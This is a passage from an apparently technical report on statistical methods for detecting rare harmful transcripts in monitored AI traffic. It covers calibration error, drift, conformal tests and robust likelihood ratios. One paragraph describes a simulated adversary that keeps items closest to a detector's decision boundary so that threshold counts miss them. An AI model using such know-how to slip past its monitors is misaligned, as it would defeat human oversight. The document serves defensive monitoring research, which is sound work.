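| 100,000 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1.05 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | | 1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

*A 3-Dimensional Likelihood analysis method for detecting extended sources in VERITAS* (2019) gives a rule of thumb that analysts can ignore this error if the model sample is ten times as large as the data. At that ratio, the signal falls by about 5%.

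Monitoring more traffic doesn't make up for a small calibration sample. A batch of a million judged against 100,000 examples gives the same signal as a batch of about 91,000 judged against a perfectly known benign distribution. With 100,000 examples, the signal from counting Ds can't exceed about 1.3, however large the batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) also notes that randomness from a fixed calibration sample persists regardless of how many items the analyst tests.

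Ignoring the penalty causes false alarms. Suppose a team estimates the number of Ds from 100,000 examples, treats the estimate as exact, and sets a cutoff that should give a false alarm on 4% of clean batches. The actual false alarm rate would be about one in three, because a calibration sample with only seven or eight Ds makes an ordinary batch look alarming.

Physicists often include the error in the fit by adding an unknown for the true rate in each bin and treating the simulated count as a separate measurement of it (*Practical Statistics for the LHC*, 2015). But this doesn't always work. Alexe and colleagues simulated a fit that had to separate two processes whose distributions differed by only 3% in half of the bins. They used as many simulated events as real ones. When the fit ignored the error, intervals that should have contained the true value 68% of the time did so 52% of the time.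 Increasing the variances by a factor of 1 + n/m corrected this shortfall for one true value, but for two others the intervals contained the true value only 23% and 12% of the time.

That was an especially hard case, because chance differences between the simulated samples made two nearly identical processes look easier to separate. Harmful and benign scores usually differ much more than those processes did. But a team that fits many narrow bins should still simulate the whole procedure, including drawing a new calibration sample each time.

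### The Li-Ma formula

Gamma-ray astronomers have the same problem when they point a telescope at a possible source and estimate the background from an empty patch of sky. Babenov and Satunin (2026), in *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis*, describe the standard solution, which Li and Ma published in 1983. If the batch has x flags, the calibration sample has y flags, and τ is m/n, then

signal = √(2 × (x × ln((1 + τ) × x/(x + y)) + y × ln((1 + τ)/τ × y/(x + y))))

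The formula comes from a maximised likelihood ratio. The ratio compares the hypothesis that the batch and the calibration sample have the same flag rate, which the analyst estimates from both together, with the hypothesis that each has its own rate. For large counts, the result can be read roughly as a number of standard deviations.

If the batch has 140 Ds and an equal-sized calibration sample has 100, the formula gives about 2.6. As a check, if both samples are benign, each of the 240 Ds is equally likely to have come from either one. The chance that the batch has at least 140 of them is therefore the chance of getting at least 140 heads in 240 coin tosses, which is about 1 in 170. When the analyst knew that the true average was 100, the chance of a count that high was 1 in 11,000.

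The formula gives only 1.1 with 10 Ds in a calibration sample of 100,000, and 3.6 with 1,000 Ds in a sample of 10 million. *Significance in gamma-ray astronomy* shows that, for a fixed percentage excess and a fixed τ, the signal grows with the square root of the expected background. Quadrupling both samples would therefore double 2.6 to 5.2.

*Tests of Statistical Significance and Background Estimation* describes a simpler statistic that Li and Ma also proposed, the excess divided by its estimated standard deviation. For 140 against 100, this is 40/√240, also about 2.6.

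The Li-Ma formula is less reliable for very small counts. Babenov and Satunin simulated it with a calibration sample five times the size of the batch and a target false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was close to 5% when the expected background was above 2.5, but the formula no longer controlled false alarms well when it was below about 0.5. A Bayesian test, which calculates the probability that the batch has the higher flag rate, had a miss rate up to two percentage points lower at expected backgrounds of 2.5 and 10. The choice between the two tests would hardly matter for the 100 expected Ds, but it might for a rarer grade like D+.

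### Scores beyond the calibration sample

An unbinned likelihood also requires the benign density at every score in the batch, including scores where the calibration sample has no examples. With decimal scores, each benign transcript has a 1 in 100,001 chance of outscoring all 100,000 calibration examples, so a clean batch of a million will contain about 10 that do. If the analyst estimates the benign density at those scores as zero, each of these transcripts gets an infinite L, and one is enough to trigger an alarm.

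One solution is smoothing, as in kernel density estimation, which replaces each benign example with a bump and averages the bumps. This assumes that the benign density changes little over the width of a bump, which matters most above the highest-scoring example. If a transcript scores one point above that example, widening bell-shaped bumps from a standard deviation of 0.25 points to 0.5 makes the example contribute about 200 times as much to the estimated benign density at the transcript's score, which could lower L by a similar factor.

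Merging bins is safer. The analyst makes the top bin wide enough to include a reasonable number of calibration examples and gives every score in it the same L. This assumes that L is roughly constant within the bin. If it isn't, the test loses power, but the false alarm rate stays correct as long as the analyst allows for the sampling error. Merging doesn't remove the √(1 + n/m) penalty, and it can weaken the signal substantially. In the running example, merging the Cs and Ds would lower weighing's signal from 4.5 to 3.2, even with a perfectly known benign distribution.

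The analyst can also extrapolate the tail. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, do this for flood forecasts, where regulators may want a level that water will exceed less often than the data can show directly. They choose a high score u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the examples above it:

share scoring above y = share scoring above u × (1 + ξ × (y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

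Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. A positive ξ means that extreme scores are fairly common, and as ξ approaches zero the tail becomes exponential. Extreme value theory justifies this formula for a wide range of distributions as u gets higher. Using it at a chosen u assumes that u is high enough and that the same process produces the scores just above u and those far beyond it.

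Small errors in ξ can greatly change the expected number of benign transcripts above a high threshold. Suppose 100 of 100,000 calibration examples score above u, and the team wants to count transcripts that score more than 5σ above u. With only 100 examples above u, the estimate of ξ could easily be wrong by 0.1. In a batch of a million, the expected number of benign transcripts above the threshold is about 17 if ξ is 0.1, 7 if it is zero, and 1 if it is −0.1. Twelve flags would be fewer than expected if ξ is 0.1, but almost impossible by chance if ξ is −0.1.

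A negative ξ also implies a maximum possible score, as *permApprox* (2026) notes, which uses the same method to estimate very small p-values. Any benign transcript that scored above that maximum would again get an infinite L. Pasche and colleagues warn that the best estimate of an extreme threshold can be too low, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval instead. None of this helps with a monitor that gives only a few grades, because it has no scores above the top grade to extrapolate to.

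An analyst doesn't always need an accurate density, though. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) studies how to decide which of two distributions produced a data set, given only samples from each. It proves that if the data set is large enough, a test can work even when the samples are too small to estimate either distribution accurately. But the paper considers data that come entirely from one distribution or the other, not a batch with a tiny harmful share.

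### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values avoid estimating a density. To calculate one, the analyst counts the calibration examples that score at least as high as the new transcript:

p = (1 + number of calibration examples scoring at least as high) / (m + 1)

The extra 1 counts the new transcript. If that transcript is benign and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores, so the chance that p is at most 5% is no more than 5%. Ties can only make p larger, so this limit still holds, whatever the shape of the benign distribution.

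But with m calibration examples, p can't be smaller than 1/(m + 1). If a team wants to identify individual harmful transcripts in a batch of a million, with at most a 5% chance of any false positive, the standard correction requires p-values below 1 in 20 million. The team would need about 20 million calibration examples before even the most extreme transcript could be flagged.

The p-values are also not independent, because they share a calibration sample. If that sample happens to contain too few high scores, every p-value in the batch is too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the correlation between any two benign p-values is 1/(m + 2). A batch of n transcripts has about n²/2 pairs, so these small correlations together multiply the variance of a sum over the batch by about 1 + n/m, the same penalty as before.

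Bates and colleagues show how this affects Fisher's combination test, which adds up −2 × ln(p) over the batch and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a cutoff. The usual cutoff assumes independent p-values. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration sample, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%. By the same formula, the rate is about 31% when the batch is ten times as large as the calibration sample.

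These figures are averages over many calibration samples, and a team usually has only one. At three times the size, the unluckiest tenth of teams would get false alarms on at least 72% of clean batches, month after month. Bates and colleagues correct the test by dividing the total's distance from its expected value, 2n, by √(1 + n/m).

Even with this correction, Fisher's test is a poor choice when harm is rare. Like adding up log L, it makes the weights too similar (about 18 for a D, 14 for a C and 9 for a B). In the running example, if the benign distribution were known perfectly, the test would give a signal of only 2.1 standard deviations, about half the signal from counting Ds.

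Another solution is to raise the p-values so that, with a chosen level of confidence, they are valid for the team's own calibration sample. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The adjusted p-values work with any test that assumes independence. They also limit the false-positive rate at every threshold at once, so the analyst can choose the threshold afterwards.

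### Testing and counting outliers in a set

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2026) presents ACODE, a method for cases where outliers are too weak or rare to identify one by one. ACODE tests whether a set contains any outliers and gives a lower bound on how many it contains.

Several tests use only the scores' ranks after the analyst sorts the calibration and batch scores together. If the batch is clean, every way of dividing the ranks between the two groups is equally likely, so the analyst can calculate the false alarm rate without knowing the benign distribution. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test adds up the batch's ranks. Shiraishi's test adds up the likelihood ratio L expected at each of those ranks, which makes it a rank version of adding up the L − 1 weights.

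Shiraishi's test is the most powerful rank test when the harmful share is small, but it still loses efficiency by relying on a calibration sample. Magnani and colleagues report that its efficiency relative to a fully specified likelihood ratio test is 1 − n/(n + m). The square root of the reciprocal is the usual penalty, √(1 + n/m). They also prove that, if L is bounded, the analyst can estimate it from the data without losing power in large samples.

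ACODE computes the lower bound by closed testing. In principle, the analyst tests every subset of the batch and finds the largest one that doesn't look suspicious. The bound is the number of transcripts left out of that subset. Shortcuts make this feasible for large batches.

In the running example, 118 Ds trigger an alarm when the benign distribution is known. If a batch has 140 Ds, the analyst has to remove 23 to get below the cutoff, so at least 23 are harmful, with about 95% confidence. If the analyst instead estimates the benign distribution from an equal-sized calibration sample with 100 Ds, the Li-Ma formula lowers the bound to 16. With a calibration sample of 100,000 that has 10 Ds, the bound is zero.

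No single test is best for every kind of outlier, and trying several and reporting the best result causes extra false alarms. ACODE chooses the classifier and the test without using information about whether each score came from the batch or the calibration sample, so the choice doesn't bias the final test. Magnani and colleagues applied it to sets of 10,000 simulated particle collisions, with 1,000 calibration examples. It gave much more informative lower bounds than a standard method for identifying individual outliers. But up to 15% of the collisions were outliers, a far larger share than most monitors would encounter.

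They also simulated an adversary that generated three ordinary items at a time and kept the one closest to a detector's decision boundary. The resulting outliers' scores were too similar rather than too high. Five standard tests were ineffective, but a version of Shiraishi's test that estimated L from the data detected the outliers. A threshold count could easily miss harm of this kind.

### Scanning without a known benign distribution

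Higher criticism, the scan over all thresholds, also has a version for calibration samples. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (2020) gives the standardised excess at each threshold as

√(m × n/(m + n)) × (share of batch flagged − share of calibration sample flagged) / √(p × (1 − p))

where p is now the share flagged in both samples combined. The test assumes only that scores are continuous. For 140 Ds against 100 in samples of a million each, the excess is again about 2.6.

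A related problem arises when each item has its own noisy baseline, for example when a team compares each user's score with that user's score last month. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (2020) finds that this doubles the detection boundary for r. Since the shift is proportional to the square root of r, harmful scores have to shift about 1.4 times as far to be detectable.

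*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) replaces the known benign distribution with the assumption that benign values are symmetric around zero, so they are equally likely to be positive or negative. Monitor scores aren't symmetric around zero, but differences between two scores can be. A team could pair each monitored transcript with a random calibration example and subtract the example's score from the transcript's. If both are benign, each is equally likely to have the higher score.

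The analyst then sorts the differences by size, ignoring their signs. In a clean batch, the signs behave like coin tosses. Arias-Castro and Wang's main test takes the number of positive signs minus the number of negative signs among the largest k differences, divides by √k, and keeps the highest value over all k. They prove that, for bell-curve data, it reaches the same detection boundary as the likelihood ratio test. When harm is rare, standard tests such as the t-test don't reach this boundary, because they give too much weight to the many ordinary scores.

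For very rare harm, a simpler test did better in simulations. It ranks the differences by absolute size and, starting from the largest, counts how many are positive before the first negative one. A run of ten or more would happen by chance in about one in 1,000 clean batches.

### Harm in the calibration sample

All of these methods assume that the calibration sample contains no harmful transcripts, but teams often take the sample from ordinary traffic without reading every transcript. Any harmful transcripts they miss are counted as benign, which makes the same kind of harm harder to detect later.

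If a team uses last month's million transcripts to judge this month's million, the test measures the change in harm rather than the amount. Suppose both months contain 200 harmful transcripts. Each month then has about 140 Ds, so there is no excess. If the number of harmful transcripts doubles to 400 this month, the Ds rise to 180 and the Li-Ma formula gives a signal of 2.2. The signal would be 4.8 if last month's million transcripts were all benign.

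Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that contamination makes conformal p-values too large when outliers tend to score higher than ordinary examples. This lowers the false-positive rate, but also the power. They measured the effect on six image data sets with a target false-positive rate of 1%:

| Outliers in the calibration sample | Actual false-positive rate | Extra power from a fully clean sample | Extra power from checking the top 50 scores |
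|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 55% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 96% | 79% |

These contamination rates are much higher than a monitoring team would expect, but the effect of contamination depends on its size relative to the false-positive rate at the threshold. In the running example, only 0.02% of the calibration sample is harmful, but this raises the number of Ds by 40%.

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration examples without reading them can raise the false-positive rate, because it also removes ordinary examples with high scores. When Bashari and colleagues deleted as many top-scoring examples as there were outliers, the rate rose to between 1.7% and 3.6%. In the running example, deleting the top 200 would remove every D, and any ordinary batch would then look alarming.

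Replacing the sample with a small clean one doesn't work either. With at most 50 examples, no p-value can be below about 2%, so a test at the 1% level never flags anything.

The method in the last column of the table works better. A reviewer reads the highest-scoring examples and removes only the harmful ones. In the running example, reading last month's 140 Ds and removing the 40 harmful ones would restore the correct background for counting Ds. Weighing would also require checking the 960 Cs, 60 of which are harmful. Checking the 10,060 Bs would add little, because Bs contribute little to the signal.

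## When benign traffic changes: drift and robust statistics

Drift is the difference between the past benign traffic in a calibration sample and the benign traffic a team is monitoring now. A new product feature, a new group of customers or a new version of the monitor can cause it. Unlike sampling error, drift doesn't shrink when the team collects more old transcripts. It also hurts weighing more than counting. In the running example, a small amount of drift is enough to make the count of Ds the better test.

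### How drift reverses the ranking

Suppose the numbers of benign Bs, Cs and Ds rise and fall together from month to month, typically by 10%. The number of benign Ds then varies for two reasons. Chance typically moves it by 10, and drift moves it by 10% of 100, which is also 10. Canonero and Cowan give the signal for a count with an uncertain background as

signal = s / √(b + σ²)

where σ is the typical error in the expected background b. For the Ds this is 40/√(100 + 100), or about 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 4.0 without drift. The formula is meant for cases where σ² is much smaller than b, which isn't true here. The error is as large as that from a calibration sample the size of the batch, for which the more accurate Li-Ma formula gave 2.6.

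Weighing does much worse. With the simple weights, each B adds about 0.006 to the total, each C 0.067 and each D 0.4. The 200 harmful transcripts raise the total by 20.4 on average, and chance typically moves it by 4.5. A 10% rise in benign traffic adds 1,000 Bs, 90 Cs and 10 Ds, which raise the total by 6 + 6 + 4 = 16. The signal is therefore 20.4/√(20.4 + 16²), or about 1.2.

A 10% rise in benign traffic increases the weighted total as much as 157 harmful transcripts would, but increases the count of Ds only as much as 50 would. The difference comes mostly from the Bs and Cs. The weights are right when only chance changes the number of Bs, typically by 100, but 10% drift changes it by 1,000. In general, 10% drift matters as much as chance when the expected benign count is 100, and more when the count is larger.

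The ranking reverses long before drift reaches 10%. If the three grades move together, weighing has the same signal as counting Ds at about 1.6% drift.

Drift also causes false alarms if the team ignores it. Suppose the team sets both cutoffs to give a false alarm on 1 clean batch in 1,000, and then has a clean month with 10% more Bs, Cs and Ds than usual. The count of Ds would raise an alarm about 2% of the time, and the weighted total about 63% of the time.

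A bigger batch doesn't solve the problem, because drift grows in proportion to batch size while chance variation grows only with its square root. With 10% drift, the signal can't exceed 4.0 for the count of Ds or 1.3 for the weighted total, however many transcripts the team monitors.

### Fitting the drift

The weighted total fails because it treats the expected benign numbers as fixed. The analyst can instead estimate from the data how much they have changed. A batch with 200 harmful transcripts has, on average, 10,060 Bs, 960 Cs and 140 Ds. If there were no harm and drift had multiplied all three grades by the same factor, the best estimate of that factor would be 11,160/11,000, or about 1.015. The expected counts would then be 10,145 Bs, 913 Cs and 101 Ds. The batch has 85 fewer Bs than this, 47 more Cs and 39 more Ds, and no common factor can explain this pattern.

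Fitting the factor costs very little:

signal² = sum of s²/b − (sum of s)² / (sum of b)

The sums run over B, C and D. In the running example this is 20.4 − 160²/11,000, or 18.0, so the signal is about 4.2. Chance typically changes the total number of Bs, Cs and Ds by only about 1%, so the batch gives a far more precise estimate of the factor than the team's prior guess of "within about 10%".

Statisticians call the factor a nuisance parameter, meaning an unknown that affects the data but isn't what the analyst wants to know. The standard way to handle one is the profile likelihood. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) defines it as the likelihood for each value of the quantity of interest, with the nuisance parameters set to whatever values make the data most probable. For a monitored batch, the analyst would:

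1. assume no harm and find the drift factor that fits best;
2. let the number of harmful transcripts vary too, and find the best fit for both;
3. compare how probable the data are under the two fits.

For the average counts above, this comparison gives about 4.0 standard deviations. This is slightly below 4.2 for the same reason that the more accurate formula for a count gave 3.8 instead of 4.0.

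*Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (2010) notes that nuisance parameters broaden the profile likelihood, so a wider range of signal strengths fits the data. Here, that broadening accounts for the drop from 4.5 to 4.2. The fit also needs something to constrain the nuisance parameter. Canonero and Cowan point out that if the background in a single count is completely unknown, the analyst can never reject "no signal", since some background would explain any count. The Bs and Cs provide this constraint for the Ds, but only if all three drift together.

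In the fitted test, an extra B now counts slightly against harm, because it suggests that benign traffic has drifted upwards. This is a problem if the harm consists mostly of Bs. In the earlier example of unexpected harm, with 400 harmful Bs and 100 harmful As, the fit would attribute most of the extra Bs to drift, and the batch would look slightly cleaner than an average clean one.

### When each grade drifts separately

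The grades may not move together. If security testers produce most of the benign Ds and novelists most of the benign Bs, a busy month for novelists reveals nothing about the number of Ds. Suppose each grade drifts by 10% independently of the others. The best weights now divide the harmful number in each grade by the full variance of the benign number, including drift:

signal² = sum of s² / (b + (0.1 × b)²)

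The Ds contribute 8 to this sum, the Cs 0.4 and the Bs 0.004, so the signal is about 2.9, compared with 2.8 from counting Ds alone. The best weights give one D as much weight as 30 Cs or about 3,400 Bs, so weighting is now almost the same as counting Ds.

The gain from each method depends on whether its assumption about drift is right:

| Method | No drift | Grades drift together by 10% | Grades drift separately by 10% |
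|---|---|---|---|
| Count of Ds | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Weighing with fixed weights | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Weighing with a fitted common factor | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Weighing with weights for separate drift | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The fitted factor is the best method when the grades drift together and the worst when they drift separately, because a change in the Bs then gives the wrong correction for the Cs and Ds. The weights for separate drift are slightly better than the count in two of the three cases and not much worse in the third.

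A team can look for evidence of a common factor in its own past traffic. If the numbers of Bs, Cs and Ds have risen and fallen in step over many months that seemed clean, it is reasonable to assume one. A handful of months wouldn't be enough to tell, and a new product could break the pattern.

The analyst could also consider several descriptions of drift at once. *Handling uncertainties in background shapes* (2014) does this for particle physics, where several formulas may describe the background equally well. It treats the choice of formula as a nuisance parameter. It also shows how to compare formulas with different numbers of parameters, since a more flexible formula will usually fit better. But the method only protects against drift that at least one of the candidate descriptions fits well.

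### A safeguard against a wrong background

Priel, Rauch and colleagues (2016), in *A model independent safeguard for unbinned Likelihood*, propose a nuisance parameter that doesn't require a list of possible errors. They assume that the background model may be wrong in the most damaging way, by missing some background that looks exactly like the signal. In monitoring terms, they replace the benign distribution with

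(1 − k) × benign distribution + k × harmful distribution

where k is the share of benign transcripts that imitate harm. The analyst fits k to the batch and the calibration sample together. Harmful transcripts should appear only in the batch, whereas imitations should appear in both, so the calibration sample limits how large k can be. A negative k is also possible, and it means that the model predicts too many harmful-looking benign transcripts.

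The safeguard protects against two mistakes. An analyst may announce a discovery that isn't real if the model predicts too little background where the signal should be, or rule out a real signal if it predicts too much. For a safety team, the second mistake would mean declaring a batch cleaner than it is.

Priel and colleagues tested a background model that appeared to fit well but used the wrong formula, a quadratic curve instead of the tail of a bell curve. Without the safeguard, data with no signal produced results of at least two standard deviations four times as often as expected, and results of at least three about 2% of the time instead of about 0.1%. The safeguard brought false discoveries back to the expected rate. They also tried kernel density estimates, which produced too many false discoveries when the calibration sample was small, and the safeguard corrected this too.

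This reduced sensitivity by less than 10% in the main examples, which had 15 signal events, 100 background events and 1,000 calibration events. The loss shrank as the calibration samples grew, and eventually disappeared. In the running example, the loss would equal the sampling penalty for weighing, so a team that already allows for sampling error in every grade would lose no further sensitivity.

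However, the safeguard uses the calibration sample to limit k, so it can correct a model that describes the sample badly but can't detect that traffic has changed since the team collected it. The team would have to widen the allowed range of k using its experience of past months. If that range has to cover the 157 apparent harmful transcripts that a 10% common drift produces, the signal falls back to 1.2. The safeguard would then prevent the false alarms but not recover the lost power, because it assumes that drift looks exactly like harm. Fitting a common factor recovers that power by assuming that the two look different.

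### One absurd likelihood ratio

A different failure needs only one transcript. Suppose a benign transcript gets a score far beyond anything in the calibration sample, and a smooth curve fitted to the benign scores gives it an L of 100 million. In the mixture statistic with e = 0.0002, it adds

log(1 + 0.0002 × 100,000,000) = about 9.9

A D adds 0.34 to the total, so this transcript counts as much as 29 Ds. This one bad estimate moves the total more than half the distance from the average for a clean batch (−8) to the average for a batch with 200 harmful transcripts (+9). If a clean batch contained such a transcript, a test meant to give a false alarm on 1 clean batch in 1,000 would give one about a quarter of the time. With the simple L − 1 weights, the transcript would count as much as 50,000 Ds.

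If the analyst caps L at 2,000, the transcript adds only 0.34, the same as any other D. In the running example, the cap doesn't lower any grade's true L, because none is above 2,000.

In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, Huber (1965) argued that a small minority of observations should never override the evidence of the majority, but that they can in an ordinary likelihood ratio test, because one factor close to zero or infinity can decide the result. He suggested limiting every factor to a range between two fixed numbers, a lower clip and an upper clip, and leaving factors inside the range unchanged. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, date the start of robust detection as a field to Huber's paper.

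### Why clipping is the best defence against outliers

Huber's test allows for a neighbourhood of distributions around the one assumed under each hypothesis. In his simplest version, a share k of the observations can come from any distribution, and the rest follow the assumed one. A broader version allows any distribution for which the probability of every event is within k of its assumed value. The analyst doesn't know which distribution in the neighbourhood is the true one, so they want the test that performs best in the worst case, called the minimax test.

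Suppose an adversary can choose any distribution in each neighbourhood and wants to make the two hypotheses as hard as possible to tell apart. On the benign side, the adversary's best move is to add benign observations where the likelihood ratio is highest, which lowers the ratio there. Once it falls to the next-highest ratio, the adversary spreads further additions over both, and continues in this way until the share k runs out. The highest ratios are then all equal to the upper clip. The same process on the harmful side raises the lowest ratios to the lower clip. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) describes the resulting pair of distributions, called least favourable, as being "as similar as possible".

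The likelihood ratio of this pair is the original ratio, clipped. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test does better against the pair than one based on this clipped ratio. Huber also proved that this test's error rates are no higher for any other distributions in the neighbourhoods than for the pair, so no other test has a better worst case.

For a monitored batch, the two hypotheses are the benign distribution and the mixture with 0.02% harm. Using the broader neighbourhood, the factors by which each grade multiplies the batch's likelihood ratio would be:

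| Transcripts per million that could be arbitrary | Factor for a B | Factor for a C | Factor for a D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.006 | 1.066 | 1.400 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 1.066 | 1.182 |
| 30 | 1.006 | 1.039 | 1.039 |
| 60 | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 79 or more | No test works | No test works | No test works |

With protection against 10 arbitrary transcripts per million, a D is worth less than three Cs instead of about five. At 30 per million, Cs and Ds have the same weight. At 60, every grade above A has the same weight, so the statistic has one factor for As and another for everything else, which makes it a threshold count. *Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2015) describes this limit of Huber's test in general as the sign test, which counts the observations on each side of a dividing line.

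The limiting test splits the scores where the likelihood ratio crosses 1, between A and B, so it counts Bs, Cs and Ds together. This wasn't the best count earlier, as it gave a signal of only 1.5 standard deviations even without drift.

### How much contamination a test can tolerate

The last row of the table shows a hard limit. The 200 harmful transcripts reduce the number of As by only about 158, because 40 of them are As themselves and a few of the others replace benign transcripts that weren't As. If 79 transcripts per million can be arbitrary under each hypothesis, the adversary can shift the clean and harmful batches halfway toward each other, so that both have the same distribution. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) shows that, in general, two hypotheses can be told apart only if k is less than half the largest difference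 between the probabilities they give to the same event.

Their paper also fills a practical gap. Huber proved that clipping gives the best trade-off between false alarms and misses, but he didn't explain how to choose a cutoff for a particular false-alarm rate. Saha and Ramdas divide each clipped factor by

average clipped factor over benign transcripts + (upper clip − lower clip) × k

This divisor is at least as large as the average factor under any benign distribution in the neighbourhood, so the average after division is at most 1. As with the ordinary likelihood ratio, a cutoff of 1,000 for the product over the whole batch then limits false alarms to at most 1 clean batch in 1,000, even if an adversary chooses the contamination after seeing the earlier transcripts. The guarantee also holds if the team checks the product after every transcript.

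This protection makes detection much less likely when harm is this rare. Clipping to protect against 10 arbitrary transcripts per million lowers the team's chance of catching the batch with 200 harmful transcripts from 70% to about 32%, even when there is no contamination.

The choice of k can matter a great deal, so simply picking a small one is risky. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) constructs distributions over just three values for which slightly underestimating the contamination makes the test fail completely, with the two error rates adding up to nearly 1 in large samples. For the same kind of distributions, a slight overestimate can greatly increase the number of observations the test needs.

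They also prove that the required sample grows by at most a constant factor if the contamination k is no larger than roughly the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart the two hypotheses are. In the running example, the squared distance is only about 4 in a million. So Huber's theory can justify a cap to guard against a few absurd scores in a batch of a million, but not much more.

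A newer test, from Saha and Ramdas's *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026), does not require specifying how harmful transcripts score. It checks whether data with a fixed number of categories, such as grades, come from a distribution outside a neighbourhood of the expected one. The test estimates the actual distribution from the observations so far, divides it by the expected one and clips the ratio. Saha and Ramdas prove that when the alternative distribution is known, the clipped ratio gives the fastest possible average growth in evidence.

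The method also has a finite-sample guarantee. With n observations and d categories, having to learn the alternative lowers the log of the evidence, on average, by at most the log of the number of ways to divide n observations among d categories. For four grades and a million transcripts, this limit is about 40. But 200 harmful transcripts supply only about 9 units of log evidence, even to an analyst who knows exactly how they score and allows for no contamination. The guarantee is therefore too weak to be useful for harm this rare. It would be useful if harm were much more common, because the available evidence grows roughly with the square of the harmful share while the limit stays the same.

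### Why a cap doesn't cure drift

Outliers and drift need opposite corrections. A cap reduces the weight of the most extreme scores, so moderate scores matter relatively more and the test becomes more sensitive to drift. A cap of 2,000 leaves the weights in the running example unchanged, so 10% common drift still lowers the signal to 1.2. If the analyst sets the cap so low that all the Bs, Cs and Ds have equal weight, the same drift lowers the signal to about 0.14.

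Huber's test could not treat drift as contamination either. A 10% rise moves about 1,100 transcripts per million out of grade A, which is 14 times the number at which no test works.

Fitting a drift factor doesn't fix an outlier, because one transcript has almost no effect on a factor estimated from 11,000 and still keeps its implausible likelihood ratio. A team that weighs scores therefore needs to cap the extreme ones and also handle drift in the middle ones, either by fitting it or by giving those scores very little weight.

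To choose between these, Fauß and colleagues recommend estimating the unknown part of the model and adapting the test if the estimate is reliable, because this uses more of the information in the data. Minimax tests are for uncertainty that the analyst can't reduce, for example because conditions change too fast. They also warn against making the set of possible distributions too large, since the test then performs badly under ordinary conditions. A common drift factor is easy to estimate from thousands of Bs, but separate drift in the Ds isn't easy to estimate, because the extra Ds could equally be harmful.

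Levy (2007), in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*, found a robust test that suits general modelling errors better than Huber's does. He limited the relative entropy, an average measure of mismatch, between the true and assumed distributions. Under this limit, the best test flattens likelihood ratios near 1 instead of clipping the extreme ones. In the running example, the factors for As, Bs and Cs are all close to 1, so a strong version of this test would rely mainly on the Ds. But Levy's result is for a single observation from a symmetrical pair of distributions. Gül (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, explains that under this kind of limit, the single-observation solution doesn't extend directly to many observations.

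Gül also studies the band model, which sets a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each score. This is closer to what a monitoring team might believe about drift. He proves that if a minimax test exists for finite samples, it is the same test that large-sample theory gives, so an analyst can derive it from the simpler theory. His results for Huber's broader neighbourhood also allow different amounts of uncertainty for the two hypotheses, which is useful because a team usually knows much less about harmful transcripts than about benign ones.

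Suppose each grade's share could be up to 10% above or below its expected value, in both clean and harmful batches. A clean batch of a million would average at most 110 Ds, and a batch with 200 harmful transcripts at least 126. For the other grades, the two ranges overlap so much that an adversary could make those grades almost useless as evidence. The likelihood ratio of the least favourable pair is therefore about 1.15 for a D and the same value, just below 1, for every other grade. For a batch of any size, the minimax test is the count of Ds.

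In that worst case, the signal is only 16/√110, or about 1.5 standard deviations, though it grows with batch size. If each grade could be off by 17%, the ranges for the Ds would overlap too, and no test could be guaranteed to tell the two batches apart, however many transcripts the team collected.

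## Estimating how many events are harmful

Once a team has detected harm in a batch, it will usually want to know how much there is, for example to check whether a new safeguard has reduced misuse. Epidemiologists call this prevalence estimation, and machine learning researchers call it quantification. As in the earlier example of 40 extra Ds, the estimate depends on what scores harmful transcripts get. A wrong belief about those scores that would only weaken a test can make an estimate several times too high or too low.

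### Correcting a count

In the running example, counting Cs and Ds flags 1,100 transcripts in a million, although only 200 are harmful. The mixture model explains the difference:

flagged share = e × true-positive rate + (1 − e) × false-positive rate

Solving for the harmful share gives

e = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper, and machine learning researchers call it adjusted count. *An Equivalence Analysis of Binary Quantification Methods* (Castaño, Alonso and colleagues) traces the idea to 1966 and lists several authors who have since rediscovered it.

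For the Cs and Ds, the formula gives (0.11% − 0.10%) / (50% − 0.10%), or 0.02%, which matches the true count of 200 harmful transcripts. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the true false-positive rate is 0.09% instead of 0.10%, the same 1,100 flags imply about 400 harmful transcripts, and if it is 0.11%, they imply none.

An error of that size is ordinary. A calibration sample of 100,000 benign transcripts contains about 100 Cs and Ds, and that number typically varies by 10 due to chance.

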